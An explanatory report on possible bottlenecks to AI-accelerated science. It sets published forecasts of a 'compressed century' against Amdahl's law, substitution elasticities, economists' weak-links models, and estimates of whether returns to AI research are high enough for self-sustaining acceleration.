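# Bottlenecks that could slow AI-driven scientific progress and delay the technologies expected from it

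## The expected path from automated AI research to new technologies

Several AI companies and some academic researchers expect artificial intelligence to compress decades of scientific and technical progress into a few years. They usually expect this to happen in three stages. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the better systems that result speed up the other sciences, and the findings lead to usable medicines, materials and machines years or decades early. Each stage has possible bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps so scarce or slow that they limit the whole process however much the other inputs grow. How long these would delay the new technologies is disputed, largely because there is too little data.

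### The three links

AI research (often called "AI R&D") is the work of making AI systems better through ideas, code, data, experiments and training runs. The first link depends on AI systems doing enough of this work, and doing it well enough, to give a large speed-up, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems add to the workforce again. They call it an intelligence explosion if the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so part of the argument comes from people with a stake in it.

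AI research uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to train the models a company releases, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. Inference compute determines how many automated researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that number by dividing the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the tokens one automated researcher would produce in a working day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one working day. This gives 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.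 The leading companies have thousands of people doing this work.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's, and that all of OpenAI's inference compute will go to research, although the company's customers want it too. It also leaves out the compute that a workforce of that size would need for experiments.

The second link assumes that a system good at AI research will be good at other research. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science but reports no test of this. One argument for the first link also gives a reason to doubt the second. Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, so an AI agent can change something, run it and see whether the change helped. Advances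 in biology, they write, may have to rely on feedback from the physical world that is slower, noisier or costlier.

The third link depends on firms and public authorities being able to test, approve, manufacture and distribute the results at roughly the pace of discovery. A downstream technology is one whose forecast date depends on AI speeding up research first. For example, an Alzheimer's cure would be a downstream technology if it were forecast for 2035 because AI was expected to have transformed biology by then. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

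### The forecasts in their authors' terms

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known version. His timeline begins with the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He kept this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Once such a system exists, he expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

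Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up because of how he thinks biology advances. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, arguably drives more than half of all progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which Amodei takes as a sign that they depend on skill rather than lengthy random search. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes generally. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a year, because experiments and hardware take time and need some minimum number of iterations.

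The CRISPR story does support him on one point, that ideas can lag behind the available facts by decades. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold rate across the field. A handful of famous successes cannot show how many other discoveries were waiting for facts that nobody had. Amodei presents his figures as guesses, and he offers a framework for improving on them. Economists ask what an extra worker or machine adds when other inputs stay fixed, and he proposes to ask the same about intelligence. His list of what becomes scarce when intelligence is abundant has five entries:

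- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments build on earlier ones, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
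- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the conduct of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight in this way.
- Physical laws, which set limits on speed, on the density of transistors and on the energy that computation needs.

Most of these limits are weaker in the long run than in the short run, and only the physical laws are absolute. AI might get around a limit it could not remove, for example by developing a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment or by designing a better system of trials. How much of the compressed century is achieved depends on how soon such workarounds appear, and Amodei gives no method for estimating when they will.

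In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use growth rates to reach a similar conclusion, "a century in a decade". They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth of the compute it took the year before, and total inference compute grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the combined effort grows at close to the AI rate.

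Their growth model accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the model, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or not quite double each year. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI does not feed its own improvement, yields a ten-million-fold increase. They rely on this large margin to address the need for physical experiments and equipment. They round the requirement up to 1,000-fold, multiply it by ten to cover these complications, and find that the increase still far exceeds it. They judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

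The factor of ten is the weak point. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not derive it from data on experiments, and it depends on more thinking making up for a shortage of experiments. They argue that this is possible because AI systems could re-use old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of researcher-years designing the rest. The margin is real only where those substitutes work, because elsewhere a thousand times more thought yields little.

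They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could supply it even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. Their forecast is therefore more likely to be right, but less useful for predicting when a particular drug will arrive. Amodei's claim is bolder because it is specifically about biology.

Neither forecast needs an intelligence explosion. Amodei expects AI to improve AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because the other scarce factors would soon limit what the extra intelligence could do. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the first link does most of the work. AI agents take over research at a leading company, and systems far beyond human ability follow within the year. (The authors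 have since revised their dates.)

Chan and colleagues also emphasise the first link. They write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward benefits such as medical cures and "highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing" "by years or decades". They give no calculation for this estimate, and for the manufacturing they cite a 2013 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues are more guarded about what would follow. They examine how AI might develop from human level (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They cannot rule out continued acceleration, but they say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with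 nanobots.

### How much AI research AI does now

People outside the companies track the abilities of AI systems mainly with two measures. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an independent research organisation, runs the main series of these measurements. Anthropic's summary of the series lists a time horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tasks can measure. The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI gives each model a single score. The index includes 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last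 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Both are test results, and neither measures how much of the work inside a laboratory AI has taken over. The main sources for that are the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably too low, because the attribution has gaps and the remainder includes code that other software generated. However, it overstates Claude's share of research, because writing code is only one part of the job and lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Anthropic says that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

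A second, broader figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded it on a scale from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). "Leads" means level 4, at which the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

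The share at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none had reached full autonomy. Such a steep rise in six months is striking even if the grading was lenient, provided it was equally lenient throughout. However, it can't be converted into a speed-up, because the index measures who did the work and not how much sooner it was finished.

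In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, with people directing it and setting the priorities, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

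All these numbers are self-reported, and in Anthropic's index the company's own model did the grading. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some outsiders suspect salesmanship. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

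On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week outside investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found that people remain in control of the research and use AI mostly as an assistant, that the company's models have been improving faster than before October 2025, and that there was no evidence of a significant bottleneck to further progress. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder for others to verify. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On this evidence, the first link is well under way but incomplete.

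### Where the obstacles act

Chan and colleagues name at least four frictions that could slow the loop in AI research, and a few more that would act later. Genewein and colleagues add others, including some that concern the supply of compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate the annual growth of "effective compute" by multiplying three trends. Each year, hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, improves about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the product would be about 4.5.

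| Obstacle | Link it affects | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns: each further advance takes more effort or compute | AI research; other sciences | Chan and colleagues; Genewein and colleagues |
| Compute for experiments | AI research | Chan and colleagues |
| Slower growth in spending on compute | AI research | Genewein and colleagues |
| More advanced models that need far more compute to run | AI research; other sciences | Genewein and colleagues |
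| Shortage of training data | AI research; other sciences, where feedback is slow | Chan and colleagues; Genewein and colleagues |
| Tasks that still need people | All three | Chan and colleagues; Genewein and colleagues |
| Training runs of three months or more | AI research | Chan and colleagues |
| Time for scientific experiments | Other sciences; working technologies | Chan and colleagues |
| Limited means for AI to act in the physical world | Other sciences; working technologies | Genewein and colleagues |
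| Supply chains for specialised materials | Working technologies | Chan and colleagues |
| Law and regulation | Working technologies | Chan and colleagues; Genewein and colleagues |

These obstacles receive uneven attention. Chan and colleagues review the evidence on each friction in AI research, finding mixed evidence on compute and none on long training runs, but they give only one sentence to the delays between a superhuman system and a finished technology. Genewein and colleagues mention robotics and regulation in a footnote and place them outside their scope. Yet new medicines and machines must pass through those later stages, however fast AI research becomes. Anthropic, which has reason to be optimistic, acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

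## Why the slowest step limits the whole

Slow experiments, scarce chips and legal approvals all limit the gain from AI in the same way. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days of that work a hundred times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 20.8 days and is only 4.8 times faster overall.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only as far as its sequential parts allow. If a share f of the work goes S times faster and the rest does not change, then

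speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

The denominator is the job's new duration as a share of the old. However large S becomes, the slow part (1 − f) remains, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f). This limit is 5 when f is 0.8 and 20 when f is 0.95. In the second case, accelerating the fast part a hundredfold makes the whole job about 17 times faster.

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work adds much more to the overall speedup than making it even faster. If AI makes 80% of the work (f = 0.8) 100 times faster (S = 100), the overall speedup is 4.8. Raising S to 1,000 increases that to just under 5, while keeping S at 100 and raising f to 0.95 increases it to about 17.

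For a project to finish ten times faster, as in Amodei's forecast for biology, the steps that AI cannot shorten must take up less than a tenth of the project's time today. If trials take more than a tenth of a drug's development time, the drug cannot arrive ten times faster unless the trials shorten too. A field could still produce results ten times as often by running ten times as many projects at once, even if each took as long as before. This works only where projects do not depend on one another's results, and the first result would arrive no sooner.

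The law also suggests why automating a striking share of research can speed it up only modestly. Anthropic says Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times faster. This is only an illustration, because it treats a share of tasks as a share of time.

### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can stand in for the slow work. In practice researchers can often trade one input for another, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run and then running fewer. Economists describe such trades with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two equally weighted inputs X₁ and X₂, output is

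Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer shifts the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(X₁X₂).

Let both inputs start at 1, hold the second fixed, and raise the first.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 1,000-fold increase in one input | Limit if that input grows for ever |
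|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | none |
| 2 | 266-fold | none |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for the growing input shrinks towards zero and the scarce input determines output. At 0.5, the CES formula becomes Amdahl's, with each input's weight replacing its share of the time. Above 1, the plentiful input can produce almost all the output by itself.

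In MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, when 600-fold would be enough. Whether the increase meets that requirement can depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Suppose research uses the two with equal weight and the number of experiments does not grow, which is not how they model it. If σ is 1, ten million times more thinking raises the combined input about 3,200-fold, well past the requirement. If σ is 0.5, the combined input only doubles. The break-even value is about 0.95. This test is too severe because experiments would grow in reality, but two forecasters who agreed on everything about AI could still differ by a factor of more than a thousand because of σ. For AI research itself, the corresponding inputs are researchers and experimental compute.

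Early measurements can mislead for the same reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. In the example with σ at 0.5, one per cent more of the first input adds 0.5 per cent to output at the start, but only 0.001 per cent after the thousandfold increase. If the inputs are hard to substitute, a company that measures what better AI adds to its research while people, compute and data are still plentiful will overestimate what the next improvement will add. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress could weaken in this way.

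### The economists' weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones come to dominate it. Fifty years later, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied this idea to AI. In their model, the economy combines many tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Even if a superintelligence made some tasks infinitely productive, the others would still limit output. Natural laws may restrict how much some of those can improve. Computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and physics limits how efficiently they can turn heat into work.

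Aghion and colleagues then treat research the same way. Suppose AI takes over one more batch of research tasks and automation stops there. With an elasticity below 1, human researchers become the scarce input, and in the standard case the economy gets a one-time boost but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. At exactly 1, the same batch raises the growth rate permanently. Above 1, research in the model can proceed without humans, and accumulating machines produces explosive growth even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues see this last result as one reason to treat values below 1 as the natural case.

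The Stanford economist Charles Jones has since developed the argument under the name "weak links". His standard example is computing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks AI may well raise growth above the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

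Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy while nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add less than 1 per cent to output. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add about 18 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating cognitive work would add 50 per cent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple output.

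Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on two kinds of evidence. The first is estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour in general, which are almost always below 1. One survey of such studies supports 0.3, and two recent papers give estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because they include firms switching tasks from people to machines, which their σ excludes. The second kind of evidence is the share of income going to computers, which rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers replaced other inputs easily, the share should have risen.

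This is good evidence that the economy as a whole has an elasticity below 1, but weaker evidence for any single kind of research. An average over shops, farms and hospitals may not match the trade-off between thought and experiment in chemistry, and a value that holds for past price changes may not hold when one input has grown without limit.

Jones and Tonetti model growth under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, in which machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, the whole economy has the 9.5-point gap seen in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent and passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060, once no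 weak links remain.

The historical figures behind these scenarios are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". The 3.6-point gap is a minimum estimate, but it falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

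GDP growth is also a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Such work holds down GDP growth but doesn't delay a new battery. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) makes the related point that AI research might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on growth. A forecaster can therefore expect both modest economic growth and the early arrival of a medicine without contradiction, provided that the medicine's development doesn't depend on a similarly slow step.

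### Ways round a slow step

Amdahl's formula treats the share f as fixed, but in AI research it has changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the formula's two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both can grow, but only capability raises the maximum speed-up, which doubles each time the share of tasks AI can't perform halves.

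Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines improved just as they did, the US private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. By this estimate, most of the growth came from automating more tasks. But past automation does not show whether machines will eventually do the last tasks. In their slower scenario, a future in which machines eventually do everything and one in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people look the same for 75 years.

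Researchers can also replace the slow step. Farmers still till the soil, but they have moved from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs and then to satellite-guided tractors. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new procedures for an old task. In the 100-day project, halving the slow fifth would cut the total from 20.8 days to 10.8 and raise the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.3. Replacing an animal experiment with a cell culture, Amodei's example, would be such a change, but it would help only if researchers could use the culture to answer the same question. If a side effect didn't show up in the culture, the delay would reappear later, when the drug reached patients.

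A third response is to spend more on whatever is scarce. The CES example held the second input fixed, but a firm would probably buy more of an input that limited everything else. If the second input grows tenfold while the first grows a thousandfold, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises about 20-fold instead of 2-fold. More spending can add laboratory space or machines, but it can't speed up an experiment that has to wait for an animal to age.

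Firms can also have less incentive to invest in the slow step when the steps around it speed up. Aghion and colleagues describe an innovation process with one stage that machines can do and a second that needs human researchers. When AI makes the first stage very fast, rivals displace each new product sooner, so firms earn less from paying people to complete the second. In the theoretical limit, with no time between innovations, the reward for human research falls to zero and growth tapers off.

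### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

Automation can keep raising the rate of progress without ever being complete. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. If that fraction is a tenth and the staff is fixed, the number of people per remaining task doubles about every six and a half years. Research speeds up as though the staff were growing, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and some work is always left to humans. The outcome then depends on whether automation proceeds faster than new ideas become harder to find.

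Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up work on software. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

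In their simple simulation, matched to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5 per cent of research tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, with growth going to infinity, within six years. That scenario assumes that no human step remains in software research, which is what a sceptic would dispute. Davidson and colleagues address the dispute with another result: hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues describe the result as applying to research on both software and hardware, and as showing what could happen in principle. (Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.)

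Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario also ends in infinite income, but in about 35 years instead of six. Both models include weak links and feedback from ideas to automation, and much of the difference in dates comes from how fast machines take over tasks in each. Jones and Tonetti base that speed on the history of industries, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent AI systems. History is the safer guide if AI resembles earlier machines, but it would understate the speed of a technology that can learn most cognitive tasks within a few years. Recent trends would reflect that speed, but they are measured mainly on tasks that AI can already attempt. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

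## Diminishing returns, and whether AI progress can feed itself

In many fields, maintaining the same rate of progress takes more research effort than it used to. If AI research follows that pattern, automating it could speed up progress only briefly. But if AI systems improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, each round of improvement will take less time than the last.

### The rising cost of new ideas

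*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so needing 18 times as many researchers for the same growth means productivity has fallen by about 94 per cent. Chan and colleagues cite the same research for farming and drug development, where steady progress has also taken more and more researchers.

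Despite the debate, Clancy's review for the OECD, also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus on what the data show. It is harder to decide what to count as research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-analysed the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Because both rose so smoothly, the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones for separating the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The data alone could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but it shows that the exact estimates are very uncertain.

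### The threshold for acceleration

The standard equation for research progress goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where

- A is the quality of AI software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is the effective amount of research labour, which includes the work of AI systems as well as people.
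- λ (lambda) is the gain from adding researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller, for instance because people duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed staff can sustain halves every time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. With human researchers, the growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means A grows λ/β times as fast as E. This ratio, r, measures the returns to research effort, or how many times A doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so each doubling of research effort has produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

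Now suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means more research labour: E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate becomes

k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

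The step E = kA is exact if A measures how efficiently models run, because halving the compute each automated researcher needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. But most estimates for AI measure training efficiency. More efficient training produces better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". The derivation also leaves out data and the compute that experiments need.

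### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the US economy and five kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | research spending divided by wages |
| Chess software | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | authors of papers |
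| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | authors of papers |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | authors of papers |

The ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability. The estimates for software are all higher than the one for the economy as a whole, but the most reliable of them, for the chess program Stockfish, is just below the threshold of 1. Stockfish's developers have published 255 measurements of its strength since 2013, along with daily counts of the tests they ran, whereas Erdil and colleagues had only a single average growth rate for each of the other kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, therefore gives most weight to the chess result. That estimate is only a little over one standard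 error below 1, so it doesn't settle which side of the threshold chess is on, let alone AI research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, repeated the exercise for three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as the measure of effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. (Ho also worked on the earlier study, and the method is the same, so the two sets of results are not independent.)

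Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for language models using one company's resources, instead of papers, as the measure of research effort. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill weight compute at two-thirds, in line with its share of the budget. By this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. Changing the measure of research effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

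These estimates could be too high. Compute for AI grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the extra chips. If experiments need compute as well as labour, and the supply of compute stops growing, Ho and Whitfill would cut all their estimates to a third of their current values, which puts every one below 1.

Other errors could make the estimates understate how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Language-model companies borrow ideas from outside. For example, the designers of the Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) used a technique inspired by computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run,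 such as better use of tools. Finally, a few exceptional AI researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. If so, better models would add more research labour than the equation implies.

### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

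For the pace to increase tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long algorithmic efficiency now takes to double. The nine doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

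With β held at 1.01, the result is 31 months if r is 1.2 and 9 months if r is 1.9. It also depends on λ and β separately, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while λ − β determines how quickly. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to 32. The available data can barely distinguish such cases. In Erdil and colleagues' results for computer vision, for example, λ could be anywhere between 0.3 and 6. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. A lower λ with the same r would make the acceleration slower.

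The equation also can't hold for long, because if the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits, and that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. The 17-month figure therefore suggests only that an r of about 1.4 would matter within a couple of years, if it lasted and nothing else slowed progress.

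### How close AI research is to the threshold

The calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. They break the feedback loop into three elasticities:

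- the return to research, which is r, although here research effort includes experimental compute as well as labour
- the response of research effort to better AI capabilities
- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms.

The product of these elasticities is the effect of one trip round the loop. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent, the product is above 1 and progress accelerates. The assumption E = kA amounts to setting the product of the last two elasticities to 1, which is why only r mattered under full automation.

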